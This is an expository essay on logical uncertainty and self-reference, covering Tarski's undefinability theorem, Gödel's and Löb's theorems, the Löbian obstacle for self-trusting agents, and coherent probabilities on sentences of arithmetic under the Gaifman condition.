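# How to model an agent's uncertainty about mathematics and about itself from outside its own language

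## What is logical uncertainty, and what does it mean to describe it from outside?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical and logical statements, whose truth does not depend on how the world happens to be. The usual example is a distant digit of pi. The 87,653rd decimal digit could not have been different, and the definition of pi is enough to calculate it, but a sensible person who has not done the calculation will put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists study what such a probability can mean and which rules it should obey. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) traces the topic to Bernoulli and Boole, and credits the logicians Łoś and Gaifman with later putting probabilities directly on the sentences of a formal language.

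The subject becomes harder when the statements are about the reasoner itself. A language that can express arithmetic can also express claims about the reasoner's own probabilities, and some of those claims behave much like the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that no such language can define truth for its own sentences. So an account of what the reasoner's beliefs mean must come at least partly from outside the reasoner's language, and "outside" can mean several different things.

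### Two ways of not knowing an output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical from empirical uncertainty using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer knows which program the computer runs but cannot predict its output. If the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, her uncertainty is empirical, and she has to look at the coin because thinking alone will never settle the question. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, her uncertainty is logical. She could look up the digit, but thinking for long enough would also settle the question, without any new observation.

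Most real cases mix the two kinds of uncertainty. Someone wondering what a program will do tomorrow may be unsure both what data it will receive and how it handles such data. In mathematics, the uncertainty is almost purely logical. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their credence (their degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They also ask how much their credence should have risen, a question that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, does not answer here.

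### Why the probability laws leave no room for the digit

If A implies B, the laws of probability require that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), since B holds in every case where A holds. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from ordinary arithmetic, and so does the implication from 1 + 1 = 2 to φ. Then Pr(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ Pr(φ), so an agent who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be just as certain of φ. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and the agent must give φ probability 0. The agent therefore can't give φ a probability of one in ten, whether φ is true or false.

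An agent is *coherent* if its credences obey the probability axioms and it gives probability 1 to every theorem. Such an agent has, in effect, finished every calculation and found every proof before it starts. Epistemic logicians, who study knowledge with formal tools, call a parallel problem *logical omniscience*. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces this problem to a 1962 book by Jaakko Hintikka. In the standard systems, an agent knows every consequence of whatever it knows, including every tautology.

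The usual defence of the probability laws, the Dutch book argument, does not show where those laws can be relaxed, because it assumes the omniscience it appears to justify. The argument treats a credence as a price. An agent with credence 0.1 in φ will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. If its credences break the laws, a bookie can offer it a set of trades that loses money however things turn out. But Garrabrant and colleagues report that the philosopher Ellery Eells noticed a problem with Bruno de Finetti's version, in which the bookie needs only to know a logical fact that the agent does not. Suppose φ is the claim that the digit is a 7, and the bookie has calculated the digit. If it is a 7, he buys the ticket and makes 90 cents. If it is not, he sells the ticket and keeps the 10 cents. We would not call an agent irrational for losing to a bookie who had already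 seen how a coin landed, but de Finetti's argument treats this loss differently because it assumes that the calculation takes no effort.

Allowing credences between 0 and 1 on such claims is not enough either. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on a discussion site, gives probability one half to the googolth digit of pi being even and one half to its being odd (a googol is 10 to the power 100). One of these cases contradicts arithmetic, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that a gambler betting on the digit wins $1 billion. By this reasoning, the gambler should value the bet at $500 million or more. This absurd result comes from giving the false case all of its logical consequences, when an agent that has not found the contradiction should not draw conclusions from it.

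Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 proposed, roughly, that the law about implication should bind the agent only once it has proved the implication. That allows a credence of one in ten, but it leaves open what the credence should be before the proof, when some credences are still more reasonable than others. For example, suppose nobody has yet worked out what a program outputs on the input 7. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an agent could give 100% credence both to the claim that the output is 0 and to the claim that it is 1, correct itself only when the program finishes, and still count as coherent in the long run. A better reasoner would notice early that the claims exclude each other and keep the two credences from adding up to more than 100%.

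### The vocabulary of formal arithmetic

A *formal language* is a fixed set of symbols with exact rules for combining them. The language of arithmetic has a symbol for zero, a mark ′ for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and logical signs for "not", "if", "every" and so on. Numbers are written by repeating the mark, so 0′ is one and 0′′ is two. A *sentence* is a complete statement in the language. "0′ + 0′ = 0′′" is a sentence, but "x = 0′" is not, because x is left unspecified.

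A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. It has a few axioms about the next number, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula: if 0 has the property the formula expresses, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A *proof* is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. A machine can check any proposed proof, and it can list all the theorems of PA, one after another, by running through all possible proofs. But no machine can determine, for every sentence, whether it will appear on that list.

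Proofs and sentences are strings of symbols, and numbers can stand for strings. The method, due to Kurt Gödel, first gives every symbol a number. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through, 0 has the number 1, the mark ′ has 2 and the equals sign has 5, so the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. These become the exponents of the first three primes:

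2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430.

Since a number has only one factorisation into primes, we can also recover an expression from its number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and therefore the expression 0′. A formula of arithmetic can then express that one number codes a proof of the sentence coded by another. Similarly, if a computer program produces an agent's credences, claims about those credences are claims about the program's output, which sentences of arithmetic can also express.

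A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *complete* if, for every sentence in the language, it proves one or the other. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that neither PA nor any stronger theory can be both if a machine can recognise its axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that adding axioms still leaves some sentences undecided, as long as a machine can recognise the axioms of the extended theory. A *completion* of PA is a consistent theory that extends PA and decides every sentence. PA has many completions, but no machine can list the sentences in any of them.

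A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which all the axioms are true. The ordinary numbers are the *standard model* of PA, but there are others. Let Con(PA) be the sentence that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove Con(PA), assuming PA is consistent. A sentence that a theory cannot prove is false in some model of it, so in some model of PA an object satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". That object is not an ordinary number, because PA proves for each ordinary number that it does not code such a proof. The model therefore contains extra elements beyond all the ordinary numbers, and logicians call such a model *nonstandard*.

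The digit of pi and Con(PA) are therefore uncertain in different ways. PA settles the digit, so it has the same value in every model and every completion of PA, and a reasoner is unsure of it only because of computation the reasoner hasn't done. Con(PA) is true in some models and false in others, so a reasoner who had derived every consequence of PA, and had nothing else to go on, could still be uncertain about it.

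### Object language and metalanguage

In a German grammar book written in English, German is the *object language*, the language being discussed, and English is the *metalanguage*, the language used to discuss it. A formal agent's beliefs are stated in its object language, and its designer or critic uses a richer metalanguage to explain what those beliefs mean.

Some statements about the object language have a counterpart within it. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of "PA proves φ", which a mathematician says about PA from outside. Through the coding, there is also an arithmetical sentence saying that some number codes a PA proof of φ, and this sentence can itself appear as a line in a PA proof.

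Truth has no such counterpart. Tarski required any definition of truth to imply, for each sentence of the object language, a statement like "'0 = 0' is true if and only if 0 = 0". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, he wanted the metalanguage to contain a copy of the object language, the means to describe the object language's grammar, and some set theory. Defining the object language's truth within the object language itself leads to the liar paradox, and Tarski concluded that the metalanguage has to be essentially stronger.

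### Three things that "outside" can mean

In the most literal sense, which comes from Tarski's result, describing an agent from outside its language means using a stronger theory that defines truth for the agent's sentences. Set theory does this for arithmetic by defining the standard model and which arithmetical sentences are true in it. It also proves Con(PA), the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Set theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, and mathematicians usually use informal English to discuss their truth.

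A modeller also stands outside the agent when choosing the set of worlds that the agent cannot rule out, and this choice largely decides what the agent can be uncertain about. In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir let the worlds differ over empirical matters but gave all of them the standard numbers, so their agent is certain of every arithmetical truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) examines this work. If the modeller admits every model of PA, the agent is still certain of the digit, but Con(PA) is open. Garrabrant and colleagues admit far more worlds. Theirs are assignments of true and false to sentences that respect "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the finite list of sentences proved so far, so the digit stays open until a proof is found. Some of these worlds are impossible, and the agent cannot tell which. The modeller needs no definition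 of truth to set them up, and a machine can check whether an assignment to a finite list of sentences meets these conditions.

The remaining meaning is a computing resource that the agent lacks. A faster computer is enough to find the digit of pi, but searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1 can't establish Con(PA). If PA is consistent, the search will run forever, and no finite part of it will rule out finding a proof later. An imaginary device that reports whether any given program ever halts could settle Con(PA) at once, but it would still be far too weak to define truth for all of arithmetic.

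### Which limits bind which agents

Only an agent that lacks the time to calculate the digit is ignorant of it and can lose money to a bookie who has calculated it. An agent with enough time can avoid both problems by doing the calculation, without new axioms or a stronger language.

More time does not remove every failure of omniscience. An agent waiting for a proof of some sentence generally cannot know how long to wait or whether a proof will come, however fast the agent is. Probabilities face a similar limit. Mercier and colleagues prove that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute a coherent probability function on the sentences of arithmetic, even with unlimited time and memory. No agent that is a computer program can therefore be fully coherent, and calling such an agent merely "bounded" understates the obstacle.

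Tarski's limit does not depend on computation. Suppose an agent is not a machine and gives credence 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. It has no logical uncertainty, but no formula of arithmetic defines its credences, because such a formula would define arithmetical truth. The agent therefore cannot describe its own beliefs in the language in which it holds them. Its designer could add a symbol for the credence function, but that produces a larger language with new sentences, and Tarski's theorem applies to that language too.

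## What can a formal language not say about itself?

Tarski's theorem, Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem all rest on one construction, which takes any property of sentences and produces a sentence that ascribes that property to itself. The construction only requires coding sentences as numbers, so it works in every language that can express arithmetic.

### How arithmetic builds a self-referring sentence

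Write ⌜φ⌝ for the code number of a sentence φ, ¬ for "not", → for "if ... then" and ↔ for "if and only if". A formula A(x), with x left unspecified, expresses a property of numbers and so, through the coding, a property of sentences. The *diagonal lemma* is the theorem that for every such formula there is a sentence D for which PA proves

D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

In other words, D is provably equivalent to the claim that D has the property A.

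The trick is to put a formula's own code number into the formula. Suppose "x is even" had the code number 50. Putting 50 in place of x gives the sentence "50 is even", which has a code number of its own. A machine can do this for any formula, and arithmetic can describe what the machine does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the full proof, which in outline runs as follows:

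1. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence we get by putting x into formula number x has property A".
2. B(x) has a code number too. Call it k.
3. Let D be B(k), the sentence we get by putting k into B.
4. By the definition of B, D is equivalent to the claim that the sentence we get by putting k into formula number k has property A. Formula number k is B, so the sentence in question is B(k), which is D.

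PA can verify the calculation in step 4, so it proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). D contains the number k and a recipe, and following the recipe produces D, so D needs nothing that works like the word "this". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value. They are different sentences and need not have the same meaning.

Self-reference is often harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives the example "This sentence contains four words", which is simply false.

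### Tarski's theorem

The trouble starts when the property is truth. Suppose the language of arithmetic had a formula Tr(x) that defined truth for all its own sentences. By Tarski's standard for a truth definition, PA would then prove, for every sentence A,

Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A.

Now apply the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬Tr(x). It gives a sentence L, the formal version of the liar, for which PA proves

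L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝).

But L is a sentence of the language, so PA would also prove Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Together, the two equivalences give L ↔ ¬L, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, no such formula exists.

Stronger axioms would not help, because the argument works for any consistent theory that includes PA. It also works without mentioning proof. Suppose that Tr(x) holds of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. If L is true, then Tr(⌜L⌝) is false, so L is not true. If L is false, then Tr(⌜L⌝) is true, so L is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no formula of arithmetic picks out the true sentences.

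According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel discovered in 1930 that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, while he was trying to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers. This gave him a quick argument for incompleteness. Arithmetic has a formula for "provable" but none for "true", so the provable sentences and the true ones cannot be the same. If everything provable is true, some truths must be unprovable. The argument doesn't identify any of them, and Gödel reworked it partly because some philosophers around him in Vienna considered the notion of truth suspect.

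### What arithmetic can still define

Tarski's theorem shows that no formula of arithmetic can define truth for every sentence of arithmetic, but there are formulas that define truth for very large classes of sentences. A *quantifier* is a phrase like "for every number" or "for some number", and the *quantifier depth* of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. The sentence "0′ + 0′ = 0′′" has depth 0. The sentence "For every x there is some y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 0′", which means that every number is even or odd, has depth 2.

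At depth 0, we can calculate whether a sentence is true, and arithmetic can describe the calculation with a formula Tr₀(x). At depth 1, a sentence "for every x, C(x)" is true if Tr₀ holds of C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. Arithmetic can express this as "for every n, the sentence we get by putting n into C satisfies Tr₀". "For some x" works the same way, and truth tables handle "and", "or" and "not". This gives a formula Tr₁, from which we can build Tr₂, and so on to any depth. The twin prime conjecture needs only a few nested quantifiers, so one of these formulas covers it and every other sentence of the same depth.

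Truth predicates of bounded depth avoid the liar paradox. Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬Tr₂(x), for example, gives a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not a true sentence of depth 2 or less". Its depth is greater than 2, so it is true, and PA can prove it. A formula that defined truth at every depth would itself have some fixed depth, so its liar sentence would fall within its range and produce a contradiction.

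If a program computes an agent's credences, the agent can state any of them in arithmetic and, with enough time to run the program, prove in PA that it has stated them correctly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whenever a machine can decide whether a relation holds, PA can prove the right answer in each case. Let Cr(x, q) be the formula "the program outputs credence q for sentence x". If the program outputs 0.1 for φ, PA proves Cr(⌜φ⌝, 0.1) and disproves Cr(⌜φ⌝, 0.2). The agent can also form sentences like the *probabilistic liar*, a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below some threshold.

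The agent cannot express the general claim that everything it is certain of is true. For any single sentence φ, it can write "if my credence in φ is 1, then φ". To say this about all sentences at once, it would need the truth formula that its language lacks.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

An agent that relies on proofs has the same difficulty. "Everything PA proves is true" is not a sentence of arithmetic, and the nearest substitute is a separate sentence for each A:

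Prov(⌜A⌝) → A,

where Prov(x) is the formula "some number codes a PA proof of sentence x". Logicians call these sentences *reflection principles*. Someone who believes PA's axioms will believe every one of them, so we might expect PA to prove them all. But let A be 0 = 1. Since PA proves that 0 and 1 are different, this reflection principle amounts to Con(PA).

*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* applies to PA and to any other theory that contains elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. If such a theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. For PA, the diagonal lemma applied to ¬Prov(x) gives a sentence G such that PA proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If PA proved G, a machine could check the proof, so PA would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝) and therefore ¬G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. PA can itself carry out this argument, so it proves Con(PA) → G.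 If it also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent.

Redefining "proof" does little to get round this. Under J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 definition, a proof of a sentence counts only if no proof of its negation comes earlier in the list of possible proofs. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one, yet PA can prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. But this rules out only a proof of 0 = 1 that comes before the known proof of 0 ≠ 1, and a finite search could have ruled that out too.

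In 1955, Martin Löb showed that PA proves a reflection principle Prov(⌜A⌝) → A only if it proves A. This is *Löb's theorem*, and one proof uses Gödel's second theorem. Suppose PA proves Prov(⌜A⌝) → A, and add ¬A to PA as a new axiom. The extended theory then proves ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), the claim that PA does not prove A. If PA does not prove A, adding ¬A cannot lead to a contradiction, and this argument can be formalized in the extended theory. The extended theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding ¬A to PA leads to a contradiction, PA proves A.

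The same pattern appears in Haskell Curry's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and since it is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable". The reasoning then works only with an extra premise, the reflection principle for "Santa Claus exists", and a theory that proves this premise also proves that Santa Claus exists.

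### An agent that wants to trust its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to set this up runs into a problem the paper calls the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent runs a reactor and takes an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can prove that the successor will act only if PA proves the action safe. To approve the handover, it must also prove that if PA proves an action safe, then the action is safe. This is a reflection principle, and if PA proved it for every action, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove that every action is safe, including causing a meltdown. The agent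 must therefore either reject the successor or check the successor's actions one by one, even though it wanted a successor that could deal with situations it had not worked through.

The agent can trust a proof that it can see. For any particular number n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A", because either n codes a proof of A and PA proves A, or it does not and PA proves that it does not. But PA cannot always prove the general claim "if some number codes a proof of A, then A", which also covers proofs that nobody has found yet.

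The agent can also approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. PA can prove the reflection principles for any finite set of its own axioms, using the truth formulas for fixed depths, so a successor limited to the first million axioms of PA would pass the test. But that successor could not approve a copy of itself by the same method, so each generation would have to use a weaker theory than the one before.

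An agent that acts on probabilities does not need to prove the reflection principles and might instead give them high credence. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, but according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), he did not show that they would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility.

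### What someone who trusts the system can prove

People outside a system can assume that it is reliable, and this lets them prove things that the system cannot. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that judges whether programs halt and may answer "don't know". The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, and people *trust* it if they assume that it is accurate.

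In the simplest example, a system that judges whether programs halt always finishes its work, and someone writes a program that runs the system on the program's own code. If the system answers that the program halts, the program loops forever. If the system gives any other answer, the program stops at once. An accurate system therefore cannot answer that the program halts, so it must give another answer, and the program does halt. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself has to answer "don't know".

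The outsiders can prove more than the system only because they assume it is accurate. Without that assumption, they can prove only that the program halts *if* the system is accurate, and the system can prove that too. If the system took its own accuracy as a premise, it would conclude that the program halts and give that answer. The program would then enter its loop, making the premise false. The outsiders can assume the system is accurate without making that assumption false, because the program does not respond to their conclusions. Their conclusion may still be wrong if the system is inaccurate.

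Panigrahy and Sharan prove two further results that bear on bounded and uncertain reasoners. For any time limit T, they construct a program that does not halt within T steps. People who trust the system have a short proof of this, but the system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. They also relax accuracy to a form of calibration. Unless the system always abstains on a program, its probability of answering "halts" must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. For any calibrated system that always finishes, some program provably halts with probability at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

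Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted system cannot reason at a human level. This depends on their strict definition of "human level", which requires the system to be able to solve every problem for which a human has a proof, so a system falls short if it fails on a single purpose-built program. They accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Engineers could train a new system to handle that program, but someone could then write another program that the new system can't handle.

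### How a stronger theory defines truth

A mathematician who trusts PA can prove that it is reliable, instead of just assuming so, by moving to a theory that defines truth for arithmetic. The definition starts from clauses that explain the truth of complicated sentences through simpler ones. An equation is true if its two sides name the same number. "Not A" is true if A is not, and "A and B" is true if both parts are. "For every x, A(x)" is true if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true. A sentence then counts as true if it belongs to a set of sentences that obeys all the clauses.

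Arithmetic cannot express the last step. Its variables stand for numbers, and a number can code only a finite list of sentences, but the truth of one sentence beginning "for every" can depend on infinitely many others. Set theory can refer to infinite sets directly. It can prove that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of proof lead only from truths to truths, so everything PA proves is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, PA does not prove it, and so set theory proves Con(PA). Another method is to add a new symbol for truth to arithmetic, with axioms for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* discusses many such systems.

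Adding a truth symbol to a language starts a hierarchy of languages. If the language of arithmetic is level 0, level 1 adds a symbol for "true at level 0". Level 1 then has a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true at level 0". That sentence is true, without paradox, because it contains the new symbol and so does not belong to level 0. But Tarski's theorem also applies to level 1, so defining truth for level 1 requires level 2, and so on without end. Even a language that combined all the finite levels could not define its own truth and would need another level above it.

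### Demski's agent that climbs the hierarchy

In *self-referential probability theory*, a post to an online discussion group, Demski (2009) suggests that an agent can cope with this limit by changing over time. He argues that no rational system can fully understand itself, but it can learn about itself, and in doing so it becomes a different system. It keeps climbing the hierarchy without ever finishing. On this view, the agent will later occupy the outside position from which we can say what its present beliefs mean.

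Demski's sketch begins with a logic that can refer to its own sentences, and whose description of itself changes whenever the agent adopts a new axiom. The agent assigns probabilities to its own sentences and starts with less than full confidence even in its axioms, so that mathematical facts still seem to need explaining. Demski had no satisfactory rule for updating these probabilities, and he said the idea needed a formal version before anyone could evaluate it properly.

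We can still test part of the idea on a simpler agent. This agent starts with PA and at each stage adds a truth symbol for its current language, with suitable axioms. At the first new stage, it can prove Con(PA) and every reflection principle for PA. At each later stage, it can define truth for everything it could express before.

However, the agent cannot prove beforehand that moving to the next theory is safe. The next theory includes the current one, so a proof that the next is consistent would also prove the current one consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The agent needs some other reason to go on, and Demski offers one later in the discussion. He says it seems reasonable to think that standard set theory is probably consistent, since it has been around for a long time and nobody has found a contradiction. He also mentions a difficulty that Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out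 to him. A reasoner with computable starting probabilities can become arbitrarily confident that a program will never halt, and then see it halt. A search for contradictions is such a program, so a long record without one is evidence that the next step is safe but can't guarantee it.

The climb as a whole also has a limit. If a program controls the climb, a machine can list every axiom the agent will ever adopt, and these axioms together form a single theory. By Gödel's second theorem, this theory cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Any proof available to the agent at some stage would also be a proof in the combined theory. The agent can therefore state from the beginning that it will never contradict itself, because arithmetic can describe its program, but it will never reach a stage at which it can prove this. Similarly, every sentence the agent uses gets a truth definition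 at some later stage, but no stage has a definition that covers them all.

The agent could escape the argument about proof by taking new axioms from a source that no program can reproduce. It would then have to trust that source without proving it reliable, and it still could not define truth for whatever language it was using.

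## What do probabilities on mathematical sentences mean, and can they be computed?

An agent that cannot define truth for its own language might use probabilities instead, since a credence of 0.6 does not settle whether a sentence is true. How much this helps depends on what the probabilities mean. The standard definition is stated outside the agent's language. It gives possible worlds weights that add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true.

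The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted probabilities on sentences for an *inductive logic*, a formal theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. In work that began in 1956, he asked for a language that can state the hypotheses of science, and so includes at least arithmetic, and for probabilities that are in some sense accessible. He compared an inductive logic to the design of a learning machine, which must be able to calculate its own probabilities. Mercier and colleagues work out how accessible the probabilities can be once the language contains arithmetic.

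### Weights on completions

Suppose an agent is certain of PA's axioms, and we list all the sentences of arithmetic in some order as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. A completion of PA contains either φ or ¬φ, but not both, for each sentence φ in the list. We start with a total weight of 1 and divide it between the completions that contain φ₁ and those that contain ¬φ₁. We then divide each share according to φ₂, and so on. If PA and the sentences chosen so far for a share prove the next sentence or its negation, the whole share goes to the completions that contain whichever is proved. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the completions that contain it.

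For example, if we give a weight of 0.7 to the completions that contain Con(PA) and 0.3 to those that contain its negation, the agent has credence 0.7 that PA is consistent. Its credence in a claim about a digit of pi must still be 0 or 1, because all the completions agree about the digit.

Mercier and colleagues prove that every coherent credence function over PA corresponds to such a division of weight, and vice versa. A completion contains infinitely many answers, but a credence concerns only finitely many of them, so some weight might disappear as the list of answers grows. The compactness theorem rules this out, because if no model makes every sentence on an infinite list true, then some finite part of the list has no model. An infinite list of answers that fits no completion therefore contradicts PA after finitely many steps, and has weight 0 from that point on.

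We can also put the weights on models of PA. The sentences true in a model form a completion, and two models can share a weight if they agree on every sentence in the agent's language. Set theory proves Con(PA), so a modeller working in set theory knows that 0.3 of the agent's weight lies on completions containing false sentences about the ordinary numbers. The agent cannot correct this by learning a sentence that is true only in the standard model, because its language has no such sentence.

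### The Gaifman condition

In 1964, Haim Gaifman introduced a rule that connects the probability of a claim about all numbers to the probabilities of claims about particular numbers. The *Gaifman condition* is that, as n grows,

P(for some x, F(x)) = lim P(F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n)).

Gaifman and Marc Snir used the same rule in 1982 for a language that contains arithmetic and also has empirical predicates, such as "swan number x is white".

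The Gaifman condition is natural when every object has a name. If swan 0, swan 1, swan 2 and so on are all the swans, a black swan exists exactly when one of them is black. Mercier and colleagues prove that if every world contains only named objects, any coherent credence function over those worlds satisfies the condition. Gaifman and Snir's worlds all have the ordinary numbers as their objects, so the condition follows from their other assumptions.

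Over PA the condition matters, because nonstandard models contain objects that no numeral names. For each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, so the probability that one of the first n numbers codes such a proof is 0, however large n is. The Gaifman condition then requires ¬Con(PA) to have probability 0 too, so the agent that gave it 0.3 violates the condition.

Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, use the condition to explain how an agent can learn a general law from examples. Take the law that all ravens are black. The law implies that the first n ravens are black, so by the definition of conditional probability,

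P(law, given that the first n ravens are black) = P(law) / P(the first n ravens are black).

Suppose the law starts with probability 0.1. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that the first n ravens are all black falls towards 0.1 as n grows, so the law's probability given those ravens rises towards 1. Without the condition, the first probability might fall only to 0.4. The law's probability would then never exceed 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, however many black ravens the agent saw. The other 0.3 of that 0.4 lies on worlds where every raven with a name is black but some raven without a name isn't.

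The agent also has to start with a probability above 0, because no evidence can raise a probability of 0. Hutter and colleagues connect this with Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero. The strong form of their version gives a positive probability to every sentence that is true in some model. This conflicts with the Gaifman condition, which gives ¬Con(PA) probability 0 even though it is true in some model of PA. They therefore use a weaker form that is compatible with the Gaifman condition, and they construct a credence function that obeys both and learns in the limit.

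### How the Gaifman condition turns probability into truth

Mercier and colleagues prove that if an agent is certain of PA and its coherent credence function obeys the Gaifman condition, the function gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. The proof adds one quantifier at a time.

1. Start with sentences that a finite calculation can check, such as "0′ + 0′ = 0′′". PA proves the true ones and disproves the false ones, so coherence gives them probabilities of 1 and 0.
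2. Now take "for some x, F(x)", where a finite calculation can check F for each number. If the sentence is true, some number k has the property, PA proves F(k), and the sentence has probability 1. If it is false, PA disproves F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. The probability that one of the first n numbers has the property is then always 0, and by the Gaifman condition the whole sentence has probability 0.
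3. "For every x, F(x)" is the negation of "for some x, not F(x)". Its probability is 1 minus a probability that is already correct.
4. Next take "for some x, for every y, G(x, y)". By step 3, the claim "for every y, G(k, y)" has the correct probability for each k. If it is true for some k, the whole sentence has probability 1. If it is false for every k, any finite number of these claims joined by "or" still has probability 0, and the Gaifman condition again gives the whole sentence probability 0.

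Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so repeating steps 3 and 4 covers every sentence. The twin prime conjecture, for example, has the form "for every x, for some y, G(x, y)". Negating the sentence in step 4 gives a sentence of this form, so step 4 already fixes the conjecture's probability.

Two details in the preprint by Mercier and colleagues need correcting. When sentences φ and ψ exclude each other, the theorem as stated gives the probability of "φ or ψ" as the product of their probabilities, but the proof needs the sum. For step 2, they cite only the facts that PA proves true sentences of this form and that theorems have probability 1. The false sentences also need the Gaifman condition.

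An agent of this kind has no uncertainty about arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can define its credence function. The outside description still makes sense because set theory can define the function, but the function is far from anything a learning machine could use.

Gaifman and Snir knew this, so they counted a credence function as definable if arithmetic can define its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 50 is white and swan 51 is not". These values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that such sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the numerals, so the accessible part of the function leaves out the rich language that Putnam asked for. Using the truth formulas for sentences with a fixed number of quantifiers would instead make the credences definable for each such class. Mercier and colleagues reject this option too, because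 the credences would be computable only for sentences that a finite calculation can check.

### Approaching a completion sentence by sentence

If we drop the Gaifman condition and keep only coherence, some credence functions are definable in arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues start from Solomon Feferman's 1960 observation that arithmetic can define a completion of PA. To construct it, we go through the list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, adding each sentence if the theory built so far does not disprove it, and its negation otherwise. Neither choice can introduce a contradiction, and the resulting theory decides every sentence.

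No machine can carry out these steps one after the other, because it might search forever for a disproof that does not exist. But it can make guesses and revise them. On day t, the machine looks only at the first t possible proofs and adds each sentence unless it has found a disproof. Its guess about φ₁ can change at most once, from "yes" to "no". After that guess has settled, the guess about φ₂ can change at most once more, and so on. The guess about each sentence is therefore right from some day onward. The guesses about the first n sentences can change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, but we can't calculate the day of the last change. The completion is therefore *limit-computable*, meaning that a computable sequence of guesses approaches it, but with no computable bound on the remaining error.

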